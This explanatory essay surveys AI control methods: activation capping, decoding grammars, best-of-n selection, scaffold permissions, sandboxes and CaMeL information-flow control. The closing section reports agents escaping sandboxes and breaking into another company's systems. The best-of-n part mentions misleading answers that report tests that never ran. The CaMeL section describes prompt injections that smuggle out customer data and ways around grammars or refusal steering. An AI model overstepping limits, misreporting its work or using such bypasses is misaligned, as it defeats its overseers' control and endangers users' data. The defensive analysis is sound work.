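In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied the character a chatbot plays by default. They had three open-weight models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, answer questions as 275 characters, from a consultant to a ghost. They then subtracted the average activations for these roles from the average for the model's normal answers. The resulting direction measures how close a model is to its usual assistant persona.

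In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near that persona when they helped with coding or writing, but drifted away from it when users confided emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness. In one such conversation, a Llama model encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

To limit drift, Lu and colleagues used a conditional edit called activation capping:

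$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\; 0)$$

If the activation's component along the direction $v$ is below a threshold $\tau$, the edit raises it to $\tau$; otherwise it does nothing. With $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $\tau = 4$, an activation of $(2, 1)$ has a component of 2, so the edit changes it to $(3.2, 2.6)$, which has a component of 4. An activation of $(2, 4)$ has a component of 4.4, so the edit leaves it unchanged.

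Lu and colleagues applied the cap at 8 of 64 layers in a Qwen model and 16 of 80 in a Llama model. The cap reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful persona, without lowering scores on four ability benchmarks. When they replayed the conversation with the distressed user, the capped model recognized the signs of distress. The 60% may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the layers and threshold using the same tests. These jailbreaks succeeded 65 to 89% of the time without the cap, so at least a quarter would still work with it. The researchers did not test frontier models or models trained to reason at length, and they describe using capping in a real product as an open challenge.

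Text can also counteract drift. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), where models had to maintain an assigned persona, repeating the full description or adding reminders slowed the decline by 22 to 38%. Instructions about specific behaviour, added only when drift passed a threshold, slowed it by 87%. In long coding sessions, *ContextEcho* (2026) tested a shorter remedy, a text of about 78 tokens that reminds the model of its identity and shows it the required format. This raised the rate at which models followed other strict formats by 8.1 percentage points, but a placebo text with the same structure worked as well. Neither paper compares its remedy with capping, so it isn't clear which works better. An advantage of the text remedies is that API customers can use them.

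### What steering still offers

The clearest advantage of steering is that its strength is adjustable. A developer can raise $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.6, but can't dependably get slightly more candour by asking for it in words. Steering is also easy to undo and needs little data. In SteerScope, the difference of averages kept much of its modest effect with only a few examples.

Steering may also help when a developer can recognize a quality but not describe it. The company's engineers could sort past answers into ones they trusted and ones they didn't, then compute a vector from the two groups without agreeing on what made an answer trustworthy. This is plausible but poorly tested.

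In *On representation steering*, Wu (2025) argues for using steering to suppress behaviour. Later text in the context can override an instruction in a prompt, but it can't delete a steering vector. Wu cites a trained form of steering that resisted jailbreaks that prompting failed to stop. But later text still changes the activations, so an attacker may be able to counteract the vector without removing it.

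Wu is sceptical of the common argument that steering takes few resources to run. An instruction of 100 tokens takes up about 2.5% of the memory a model uses for a context of 4,096 tokens, and a smaller share of a longer one. A vector takes up even less, but the saving is too small to matter. Steering takes far more resources to test. Zeng and colleagues estimate that a full search over settings takes around 10 hours of processor time per trait, and Ong and colleagues needed about 128,000 steered outputs per model to measure side effects directly. A new model also needs new vectors, since its activations are different.

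### Who can apply and remove an edit

Users of a hosted model can't turn off an activation edit, though they may find inputs on which it fails. An API customer who wants a steering vector has to either persuade the provider to offer one or switch to an open-weight model.

A steering vector is easier to audit than a training run, because an auditor with the weights and a record of the edit can rerun a request with and without the vector. This comparison shows how the edit changed a particular answer, but not how it will affect other requests. Outsiders who see only the output can't make the comparison.

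When people can download a model, activation edits mostly benefit the person who downloads it. That person can delete the developer's hook or add other vectors, including ones that weaken refusals. The developer could keep a constant vector in the model file by adding it to the biases. Capping can't be saved this way because it depends on the activation at each token, so it works only if the recipient runs the extra code.

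## Decoding: constraining which tokens are chosen

Decoding controls act after the model computes its logits, so they can only affect which token the software picks. Some can make an output impossible, which training and steering cannot guarantee.

### Temperature, top-p and logit bias

Suppose the company's coding agent has begun a tool call. The next token is either `query`, which starts the name of the database tool, or `upload`, which starts the name of a file-sharing tool. Their logits are 3 and 1, so softmax gives them probabilities of about 88% and 12%.

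Temperature is a number $\tau$ that divides every logit $z_i$ before softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

A temperature below 1 raises the probability of the most likely token, and one above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. At zero, the software takes the token with the highest logit. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold, then discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens instead. A logit bias adds a chosen number to one token's logit.

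| Setting | `query` | `upload` |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no other change | 88.1% | 11.9% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| Temperature 2 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| Top-p of 0.8 | 100% | 0% |
| Logit bias of −2 on `upload` | 98.2% | 1.8% |

Lowering the temperature and biasing against `upload` have the same effect here, but only because the model already gave `query` a higher probability. If the two logits were swapped, a temperature of 0.5 would raise `upload` from 88% to 98%, while the bias would lower it to 50%. A low temperature therefore makes an agent more predictable but not necessarily safer. The top-p cut also depends on the model's probabilities. If a prompt injection raised `upload` to 25%, `query` alone would no longer reach the 80% threshold, and `upload` would be a candidate again.

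A large enough negative bias rules out a token in practice, but it may not stop the agent from calling the tool. The agent might still produce the tool's name from shorter tokens, such as `up` and `load`. The bias also prevents the agent from using the banned token in an ordinary explanation.

### Hard constraints and the approved destinations

A hard constraint gives some outputs a probability of exactly zero, while soft reweighting only makes them less likely. This difference matters more as the agent makes more choices. With the bias of −2, `upload` has a 1.8% chance at each such choice, so the agent has an 84% chance of picking it at least once in 100 independent choices.

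The usual hard constraint is a grammar, a formal set of rules that defines which texts are valid. Before each token, a parser works out which tokens could come next and still lead to a valid text. Decoding then sets the probability of every other token to zero. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, gives the rule as

$$q_t(v) = \frac{p_t(v)\,\mathbf{1}[v \in V_t]}{Z_t}$$

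Here $p_t(v)$ is the model's probability for token $v$ at step $t$, $V_t$ is the set of permitted tokens, and $Z_t$ is their total probability. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals one for tokens in $V_t$ and zero for the rest.

Suppose the file-sharing tool takes a text and a destination, and each destination is a single token. The company approves only its own ticket system and an outside supplier's support desk. The model assigns a probability of 70% to a public debugging site, 20% to the supplier and 10% to the ticket system. After masking, the debugging site has 0%, the supplier 67% and the ticket system 33%.

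The agent can no longer use this tool to post anything to the debugging site. But masking has redirected the request instead of turning it into a refusal, and in two cases out of three the request goes to another company. To prevent this, the grammar must also let the agent back out without sending anything.

The text field is harder to constrain. A grammar can limit its length or ban digits, but "The March invoice failed for Ana Ruiz" and "The March build failed for Ana Ruiz" have the same form. If Ruiz is a customer in the first sentence and an engineer in the second, only the first breaks the company's rule. If the agent also has a tool that runs arbitrary commands, it can put any destination in a command, where the file-sharing tool's grammar doesn't apply.

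Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, tested a constraint similar to the approved-destinations rule. They had open-weight models write code that calls web services such as Slack and Google Calendar. Without constraints, the models that produced working code invented 31% of the addresses they called, on average. Constraints translated from each service's official specification reduced illegal addresses and arguments to zero. Correct calls more than tripled on average, but from a base of only 13%, so legal calls were still often wrong.

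Writing the constraints took considerable care. One service had 523 operations, and the researchers wrote 125 test cases to check that the rules accepted and rejected the right code. They report that models exploited even minor loopholes, which suggests that relying on a grammar for security is risky.

### Valid form and correct content

A model's output can follow every rule of a format and still be useless. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, such as extracting the details of a receipt or writing tool calls. The output had to match a schema, a machine-readable description of its fields and their types. Chavan scored this match separately from whether the content was right.

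| Model | Valid, unconstrained | Valid, constrained | Content score, unconstrained | Content score, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 92.9% | 100% | 0.871 | 0.943 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 78.6% | 100% | 0.771 | 0.986 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.6% | 100% | 0.777 | 0.991 |
| Phi-4-mini 3.8B | 92.9% | 100% | 0.929 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Constraints also fixed some content errors. Two models had written prices as text, such as "$4.98", where the schema required a number. Once decoding allowed only numbers there, the prices were correct.

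Other errors remained. One task required a web search followed by an email, but the smallest Qwen model always requested only the search. This output was valid because the schema accepted a single call. Under constraints, the smallest Llama model requested both and got full marks, although the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." The scoring checked only that the email had a body.

With 14 tasks, 78.6% means that three failed. A score of 0.2 on the search-and-email task would by itself account for the smallest model's remaining shortfall of 0.057. Chavan's examples are therefore better evidence than the averages for the claim that larger models make fewer errors of meaning.

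### When the grammar leaves out valid answers

A grammar can also make a good model worse. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) tested a constraint meant to stop models from writing TypeScript programs with type errors. In almost every setting, six models solved fewer programming problems with the constraint than without it. At a temperature of 0.1, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 82.3% of one problem set without the constraint and 72.3% with it.

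The constraint was incomplete and rejected some valid programs. For example, TypeScript allows a program to call a function defined further down, but the constraint did not. In one problem, a model normally called `isPalindrome` and defined it afterwards. The constraint blocked the name partway through, and the model completed it as `isNaN`, an existing function that tests for something else. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other runs, the model repeated the same text until it ran out of time.

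This happens because masking works one token at a time. Suppose a model starts 60% of its answers with A and 40% with B. The grammar accepts every answer that starts with B but only 1% of those that start with A. If the developer generated complete answers and discarded the invalid ones, about 1.5% of the remaining answers would start with A. Masking leaves A at 60%, because some answers that start with A are valid, and then forces the model to finish them in ways it would otherwise choose only 1% of the time.

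Biagiola and colleagues isolated the effect with TOML, a simple configuration file format. They compared a complete grammar with one that differed only in banning the optional space before an equals sign. The table shows how often the output exactly matched the correct file.

| Model | No grammar | Complete grammar | Space before "=" banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 31.3% | 48.1% | 28.6% |
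| Qwen2.5, 32B | 40.3% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, 80B | 62.5% | 62.5% | 1.9% |

The complete grammar helped the smallest model most, since that model made the most syntax errors without a grammar. Banning spaces around `=` cut the largest model's score by 97%, even though `port=80` and `port = 80` mean the same thing in TOML. About 97% of that model's runs hit the time or token limit before finishing. That drop comes from one model and one rule. The same ban hardly affected the middle model, and banning comments harmed none of the three. A developer probably can't predict which omission will matter without testing the grammar on the model that will use it.

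Training can reduce the mismatch. Biagiola and colleagues fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter model on TypeScript, rewarding it whenever its program passed the constraint's checks. Its score under the constraint rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, still below the 82.0% it achieved without the constraint.

### Field names act as instructions

The wording of a schema also affects what the model writes. Structured output usually consists of keys, which name the fields, followed by their values. Constrained decoding forces the model to write each key, and the model then predicts the value from text that includes that key.

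Le tested seven models on school mathematics problems, changing only the name of the field for the reasoning from the neutral `steps` to a full instruction to solve the problem step by step and show all the reasoning. The longer name raised one Qwen model's accuracy from 81.3% to 89.1% but lowered a Llama model's from 60.5% to 48.5%. When Le also put the instruction in the prompt, the Llama model reached 68.5%. On a harder set of problems, the longer name had a statistically clear effect on only two of the seven models, and it lowered accuracy in both.

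An engineer who renames a field to tidy up the code may therefore change the agent's behaviour without noticing. The company could try to use this effect by renaming the text field to `summary_without_customer_names`. That would add a soft control to a hard one, because constrained decoding guarantees that the agent writes the field's name but not that it leaves out customer names.

### Reweighting tokens by style

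Soft reweighting suits qualities that no grammar can define, such as reading level. An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, built a table that records how much more often each token appears in one kind of text than in others. At each step, their method takes the model's 100 most likely tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 that score highest in the table. This multiplies the odds of a boosted token against any unboosted token by about 4.5. Because the method boosts only tokens the model already ranks highly, the text usually stays fluent.

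The researchers used the method to make an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrite news articles at an elementary, intermediate or advanced level. A language model judged 84.5% of the results to be at the intended level, compared with 37.1% when they asked for the level in the prompt. About 33% would match by chance. Three human readers recognized the intended level in 63 to 78% of the texts, depending on the level.

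The comparison is unfair to prompting, because the Llama model had not been trained to follow instructions. The 84.5% is also the best result from the four strengths that An and colleagues tried on the same task. The result was 64.7% at a strength of 1.0 and fell again above 1.5, much as activation steering damages text when it is too strong. The choice of table clearly matters, though, because accuracy fell from 91.7% to 9.5% when the researchers used the table for advanced texts while aiming for elementary ones. This also makes the method easy to misuse, since a table built from toxic text pushes a model towards toxicity.

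Looking up token scores in a table takes very little computation. Earlier methods get their scores from additional language models, which have to run at every step. DExperts, for example, compares an "expert" trained on desirable text with an "anti-expert" trained on undesirable text. If each were a tenth of the main model's size, together they would add roughly a fifth to the computation for each token.

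### Rewards, repeated sampling and the errors they find

Reward-guided decoding, which adjusts the next token, and best-of-n sampling, which chooses among complete answers, can do much of what reinforcement learning does. But both depend on a reward model that only approximates human judgement.

Best-of-n generates and scores $n$ answers per request. A provider can generate the answers in parallel, so users needn't wait $n$ times as long, but the computation still costs as much. For an agent, the method uses the fewest resources when it compares several versions of one tool call before the scaffold runs any of them. Comparing complete attempts at a task would require a separate copy of the files and database for each attempt.

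More samples also give the reward model more chances to make a mistake. Suppose 20% of the agent's answers are good, 79% are poor, and 1% are misleading, meaning that they are bad but the reward model scores them above all the others, perhaps because they report tests that never ran. Best-of-n picks a good answer if it draws at least one good answer and no misleading ones, which has probability $0.99^n - 0.79^n$.

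| Answers drawn | Picks a good answer | Picks a misleading answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% |
| 4 | 57% | 4% |
| 14 | 83% | 13% |
| 100 | 37% | 63% |

Quality peaks at 14 answers, although the reward model's scores keep rising through 100. At 100 answers, the company would pay seven times as much as at 14, and the results would be less than half as good.

How serious this is depends partly on how one measures success. An earlier proof showed that best-of-n is not the best possible method for achieving a high average reward. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, respond that developers rarely have access to a true numerical reward, and usually train and test reward models on comparisons between pairs of answers. They therefore measure the win rate, or how often a judge prefers the chosen answer to an ordinary one. Best-of-n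 with a well-chosen $n$ is optimal by this measure if the reward model mostly agrees with the judge about typical pairs.

The condition on $n$ matters because reward exploitation still occurs when $n$ is too large. Sriraman and Block also propose a variant that penalizes answers the original model was unlikely to give, and they prove that its performance does not decline as $n$ grows. But the developer has to tune the penalty's strength. Choosing either $n$ or the penalty strength well requires some judgements that are more reliable than the reward model's.

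### Faults in Anthropic's serving software

Decoding can also go wrong by accident. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) traced the complaints to three bugs in the software and hardware that run the models, not to the weights.

The first bug, which began on August 5, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of that model's requests until a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made it worse. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

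The other two bugs affected the choice of tokens. A faulty setting on some of Anthropic's Google-made chips occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. The third bug was in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. Parts of the system calculated with different numerical precision and could identify different tokens as the most likely, and the approximate method sometimes returned completely wrong results. The system could then drop the most likely token from the candidates. In the example of the two tool names, losing `query` would leave `upload` with a probability of 100%.

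The third bug was hard to find because its behaviour changed with unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were on. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding it until engineers removed the workaround in late August 2025, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. Anthropic later switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

Anthropic's evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A check of the weights would have found nothing wrong, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic has since begun running quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

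Users can't identify the faulty control point from the symptoms either. When people again complained about Claude's answers in spring 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed the problem to three changes in its products and confirmed that the systems serving the model were unaffected.

### How well decoding controls hold up

A correct grammar is the most robust control discussed so far. Its effect doesn't depend on what the model has learned, so it works equally well on unfamiliar tasks and in other languages. A prompt injection can't raise a probability that decoding has set to zero, though it can still influence what the agent writes in the permitted fields. Soft reweighting and best-of-n are less robust because their results depend on the model's probabilities and on how accurate the scores are on new material.

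The easiest way to get around a grammar is to use something it doesn't cover, such as a free-text field or another tool. Users of a hosted model can't switch the grammar off, but anyone who runs downloaded weights can leave it out. Sampling settings need protection too, since some can weaken a model's refusals.

API customers may have little control over decoding. Some providers let them supply a schema or a grammar, but other settings have been withdrawn. OpenRouter gives developers access to many companies' models, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* warns that this model ignores temperature, top-p and top-k. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* notes that support for such settings varies between models, especially newer reasoning models. A log that records a requested temperature of zero therefore doesn't prove that the provider applied it.

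Grammars are much easier to audit than trained behaviour, because people can read the rules. An auditor can run an ordinary parser over the agent's past tool calls, and one invalid call would show that the constraint was off or faulty. A record of only valid calls is weaker evidence that the constraint was working, since the largest model in Chavan's tests produced valid output every time without one. To audit best-of-n, an auditor needs the rejected answers and their scores as well as the chosen answer.

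Enforcing a grammar adds little delay if the software is efficient. In Chavan's tests, the XGrammar library prepared each schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds and slowed most models by less than 4%. An older library, Outlines, took 2 to 5 seconds per schema on average and slowed four of the five models by 9 to 13%. Most of the work is writing a complete grammar, testing it with the model, and updating it whenever a tool changes.

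## Scaffold design: instructions, tools, permissions and sandboxes

A grammar can force a tool call into the right form, but the call has no effect until the scaffold executes it. Developers can use the scaffold to give the model written instructions, which it may fail to follow. They can also use ordinary software in the scaffold to limit what a tool call can do, whatever the model has written.

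### How much of an instruction file software could enforce

Coding agents usually read their instructions from a file at the start of a session. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected these files from 64 popular software projects and sorted their 2,116 statements. About 64% were policies, which require, forbid or set conditions on something the agent does. The rest described the project. Of the policies, 17% concerned only how the agent reasons, communicates or writes, such as a request to explain changes before making them. Software could in principle check the other 83% by looking at files, commands and network connections.

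Most of the checkable policies are too vague to enforce as written, though. Only 26% of them, or about 22% of all policies, named every command and file involved. "Never push to main directly" names the forbidden action, which is changing the project's official copy of the code. But "Run the full test suite before committing" doesn't give the command that runs the tests, and "Do not update dependencies without approval" depends on what the user has approved. A language model did the sorting, and people who reviewed a sample of 100 statements agreed with its labels.

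The customer-records rule is among the 16% of policies that software can't check from a single event. A network connection is harmless if the agent has read only code, but it may be a breach if the agent has just queried the database. The software therefore has to keep track of what the agent has read.

Zheng and colleagues' system, ActPlane, has the agent translate vague instructions into exact rules, which the operating system then enforces. The agent can add rules but can't weaken those the developer loaded before the agent started. Enforcing rules in the operating system also covers actions that a check on tool calls would miss. If the agent runs a script it wrote earlier, the tool call may show only the script's name, but the script still has to go through the operating system to open a file or a connection.

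On 361 personal-assistant tasks, ActPlane prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviours that occurred without it. It slowed agents by 1.9% and a demanding software build by up to 8.4%. Even exact enforcement can't make up for a rule that is missing or too narrow.

### The same model in different scaffolds

Instructions and the way a scaffold divides up a task both change what a model tends to do, but these effects are hard to measure. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, the scaffold that lowered safety scores by 7.3 percentage points also tended to drop the multiple-choice options. Gringras therefore tested five models separately on the same questions with and without options. Without options, the models scored 19.6 points higher on avoiding sycophancy and 4.8 points higher on avoiding social bias, but 9.2 points lower on general knowledge. Changing the format can move a score by more than any of the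 scaffolds did on average.

These gaps come partly from the scoring, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the open-ended ones. Subtracting them from the 7.3 points would also be wrong, because removing the options raised scores in this experiment while the scaffold lowered them. The experiment suggests that using several copies of a model is not itself the problem. When Gringras gave the whole question to three copies and combined their answers, 772 of 1,100 multiple-choice answers passed, the same number as without the copies. For open-ended questions, 837 answers passed with the copies and 843 without.

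*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, May 2026) compared four scaffolds on three frontier models while keeping each model's weights fixed. The scaffolds ranged from a plain chatbot to a prompt that explicitly told the model to help users check its answers. Coders scored 180 transcripts on how well the model disclosed its assumptions and uncertainties, without knowing which scaffold had produced each one. The explicit prompt raised one model's score to the top of the scale and had no measurable effect on another's. The sample is small, with an average of 15 transcripts per combination of model and scaffold.

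Vishwarupe and colleagues write deployed behaviour as $B = f(M, S, C)$, where $M$ is the model's weights, $S$ is the scaffold and $C$ is the context, including the users and the task. You can't determine $B$ by testing $M$ alone. If the company in the example switches its agent to a newer model, it has to test its instructions again, even if they haven't changed.

Adding more instructions can also make an agent worse. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Harnesses for Inference-Time Alignment over Execution Trajectories*, model the chance that an agent is still able to finish its task after a given stage as

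$$P = \sigma(\omega + \Gamma)$$

Here $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and $\omega$ reflects the agent's chances without guidance. $\Gamma$ is positive if the guidance favours steps from which the agent can still succeed, and negative if it favours the others. With $\omega = 0$, the agent has a 50% chance of success without guidance. Guidance with $\Gamma = 1$ raises this to 73%, and guidance with $\Gamma = -1$ lowers it to 27%. Strengthening the guidance doesn't change the sign of $\Gamma$, so if the size of $\Gamma$ doubles, the chances become 88% and 12%.

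For example, an instruction to always give a detailed cause for a bug helps when the logs show the cause, but encourages the agent to make one up when they don't. In the paper's tests on command-line tasks, scaffolds that specified only the first few steps could outperform ones that specified the whole workflow.

### Least privilege and credentials

Enforcement usually starts with least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. For the invoice bug, the agent needs to read one customer's account, edit the billing code, run tests and download packages. It doesn't need access to other customers' accounts or permission to change the database. Anthropic notes that companies can deploy an agent far more widely if it can only read a database than if it can also write to it.

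Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, explain why a language model is a poor choice for enforcing such limits. Computer security relies on a few components that behave the same way every time. If a model correctly refuses unauthorized access 99% of the time, attackers can look for the 1% of cases where it fails.

Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary software. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. An agent's task can change with each message from the user. If a user asks an agent to comment on an issue in a project's bug tracker, the agent needs permission to post a comment there. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent only needs permission to read it. Software could work out the new permissions from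 the conversation, but the agent has already opened the issue, so text written by a stranger may influence the result. A company could avoid this by having engineers choose from a few fixed sets of permissions, such as one for billing bugs, though some sets would be broader than a particular task requires.

Credentials, such as passwords and access keys, need separate treatment because anyone who obtains them can use them elsewhere. Claude Cowork keeps the user's credentials outside the virtual machine and gives the machine a single-session token with narrower rights. Anthropic can revoke that token without affecting the user's own access. The company deploying the agent could similarly keep its database password in a small separate program that takes a ticket number and returns only the account linked to that ticket. A prompt injection can't make the agent reveal a password it never had,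 but it may still make the agent misuse the one account it can read.

### Approving a destination approves everything it offers

Network limits are usually allowlists, which block every destination not on the list. An outside researcher reported a way for a Cowork user's files to end up in a stranger's account on Anthropic's own service, which was on Cowork's allowlist, even though the sandbox worked as designed. Anthropic had originally thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now suggests thinking of an allowlist as a grant of capabilities, because approving a destination also approves every function the agent can reach there. Its fix checks whose session a request belongs to as well as where the request is going.

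If the site that supplies the company's packages also accepts uploads, an allowlist that names only the site permits both uploads and downloads. A better rule would also specify the operation and allow only downloads.

### Permission requests and Anthropic's three products

Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely but required the user's approval before the agent changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic reported in its May 2026 article on containment that users approved about 93% of these requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users were careless. But Anthropic also observed approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as the number of requests grows.

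Anthropic then added a sandbox in which the agent can work mostly without asking for permission, and the number of requests fell by 84%. Users are interrupted less, but this isn't evidence that they judge the remaining requests better. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, and they interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users step in when the agent goes off track instead of checking every step, which works only if they notice that it has gone off track.

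Anthropic's three products for agents have different kinds of isolation, partly because their users differ in what they can judge.

| Product | Where the agent's commands run | What the commands can reach | Technical judgement required of the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Files from that session | None |
| Claude Code | The user's computer, inside a sandbox | Can read files and change those in the project folder; no network by default | Whether to approve actions outside these limits |
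| Claude Cowork | A virtual machine on the user's computer | Folders the user has shared | None |

A software developer can usually read a command and tell what it does. Many Cowork users can't, so asking them to approve commands would add little protection.

User approval also doesn't help when the user passes on the harmful request, as the employee did in Anthropic's internal test with the cloud credentials. Anthropic points out that its model-level defences are designed to detect departures from what the user wants, and here there was none. A human contractor with the same written instructions would probably have complied too. Blocking the outgoing connection or keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach would have worked regardless of who gave the instruction.

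### How CaMeL would handle a bug report

A sandbox can limit where data goes, but it doesn't distinguish between kinds of data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email, an injected prompt can still make the agent send sensitive data out in a plausible message. Information-flow control addresses this by labelling each piece of data and checking the labels before a tool call runs.

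CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, uses labels and splits the work between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) describe the design in *CaMeLoT*. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program, without reading any outside material. A quarantined model reads the outside material but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan, calls the tools and tracks the labels.

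Suppose an engineer asks the company's agent to explain bug report 812 to an outside supplier, using customer 4417's account to find the cause. The privileged model might write this plan:

```
report  = read_bug_report(812)
account = query_database(customer=4417)
summary = quarantined_model("Explain the fault", report, account)
send_message("supplier", summary)
```

Suppose also that the report contains a hidden instruction to send every customer record to a stranger. In an ordinary agent, the model that reads this instruction can also call the tools. In CaMeL, the plan was complete before any model read the report, and no step in it sends anything to the stranger. The quarantined model may follow the instruction, but it can only return text, so at worst it puts the wrong content in `summary`.

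That content could still include customer data, which is where the labels matter.

| Value | Source | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| `report` | A member of the public | Anyone |
| `account` | The customer database | Company staff |
| `summary` | Both of the above | Company staff |

Only people who may read both inputs may read the summary:

$$R(\text{summary}) = R(\text{report}) \cap R(\text{account})$$

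Before the interpreter sends the message, it runs a policy, a short function that returns "allow" or "deny". The company's policy allows a message only if every recipient has permission to read its contents. The supplier doesn't have permission to read `summary`, so the interpreter blocks the message without anyone having to judge whether the text identifies a customer.

The same property makes the design inconvenient. The summary might contain only the fact that invoices fail when the tax field is empty, which the company could safely tell the supplier. The interpreter would still block it, because the quarantined model read the account while writing the summary. The engineer would have to approve the release or ask for an explanation based only on the report and the code.

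CaMeL assumes the user's request is trustworthy. If the engineer pasted in a harmful prompt, the privileged model could write the harmful step into the plan. The labels might still block that step, but only if the company had labelled the data correctly.

CaMeL checks each tool call when the interpreter reaches it, so an agent may do a lot of work before the last step fails. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan before it runs. It models every path the plan could take and checks those paths against rules, such as one that forbids messages to outsiders until a manager has approved them. If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model receives a description of that path and can repair the plan. CaMeLoT simplifies loops conservatively, so it may reject some safe plans.

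### How many tasks survive the policies

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, tested CaMeL on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs with its policies on, about half as many as with them off. Another system, TypeGuard, also completed fewer tasks when its developers turned on similar policies, dropping from 15 to 8 on a set of 21 workplace-chat tasks.

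Separating the two models provided much of the protection by itself. Of the 144 combinations of task and attack, 97 required a tool call or a file that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. On the other 47 combinations, CaMeL without policies withstood the attack in 138 of 141 runs with one of the models. Turning on the policies stopped every attack. On this evidence, the policies added a little security and roughly halved the number of completed tasks. However, the attacks were fixed in advance, and an attacker who studied the defence would probably have more success against the version without policies.

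Garby and colleagues also built their own agent, which always enforces labels but lets a plan explicitly "endorse" untrusted data for a particular use. It completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL did with policies on, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both cases, the user had asked the agent to make a payment following instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. A label records where the file came from but can't show whether the payment request in it is genuine.

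Their design also has computer-checked proofs that its interpreter enforces the labels, apart from the exceptions that endorsements create. CaMeL has no such proofs, and Garby and colleagues found that it can miss information that leaks through the steps a plan skips.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds, in an abstract model of systems with several agents, that assigning sensitive tools to specific agents can reduce the loss of usefulness. For example, a company could let one agent query the customer database and have others handle work that doesn't need it. Agents that never receive customer data could then write to suppliers freely.

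### Debugging and other tasks that no fixed plan can cover

A plan written before the agent has read anything works better for a bank transfer than for debugging. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to run tests and fix whatever fails. Its next step depends on the error messages, which each fix can change. It may also find that the fault occurs only on the live system and that it needs a log its permissions don't cover. Only six of the 97 tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark require a change of plan or policy, so the benchmark probably overstates how useful fixed plans are.

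Fixed policies can be too strict and too lenient at once. Xiang and colleagues discuss a rule from CaMeL that lets an agent send money only to a recipient the user has named. The rule blocks a legitimate request to pay a bill whose details are in an email. But if the user asks the agent to repay a friend for flowers, and the agent looks up the price online, the rule doesn't stop a web page with a false price from inflating the payment.

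Xiang and colleagues accept that some of these decisions need a learned model, even though prompt injections can mislead it, so they would restrict what the model reads and decides. If the company's agent requests a new log, the model that reviews the request would receive a structured description of the proposed change, but not the bug report or error messages that led to it. A stranger's text would then have far fewer ways to influence the decision. Other decisions need a person. For example, only the user can say what they mean by "urgent emails". But frequent questions bring back approval fatigue, so they suggest learning users' preferences and asking most questions at the start.

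### Agents that get out of their environments

The main objection to relying on enforcement is that designers must anticipate how an agent might get out, and capable agents have found ways nobody anticipated. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models under internal testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Another agent got out in September, after OpenAI had strengthened its controls, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026). Some of Anthropic's models have also left a sandbox to complete a task. The company observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal.

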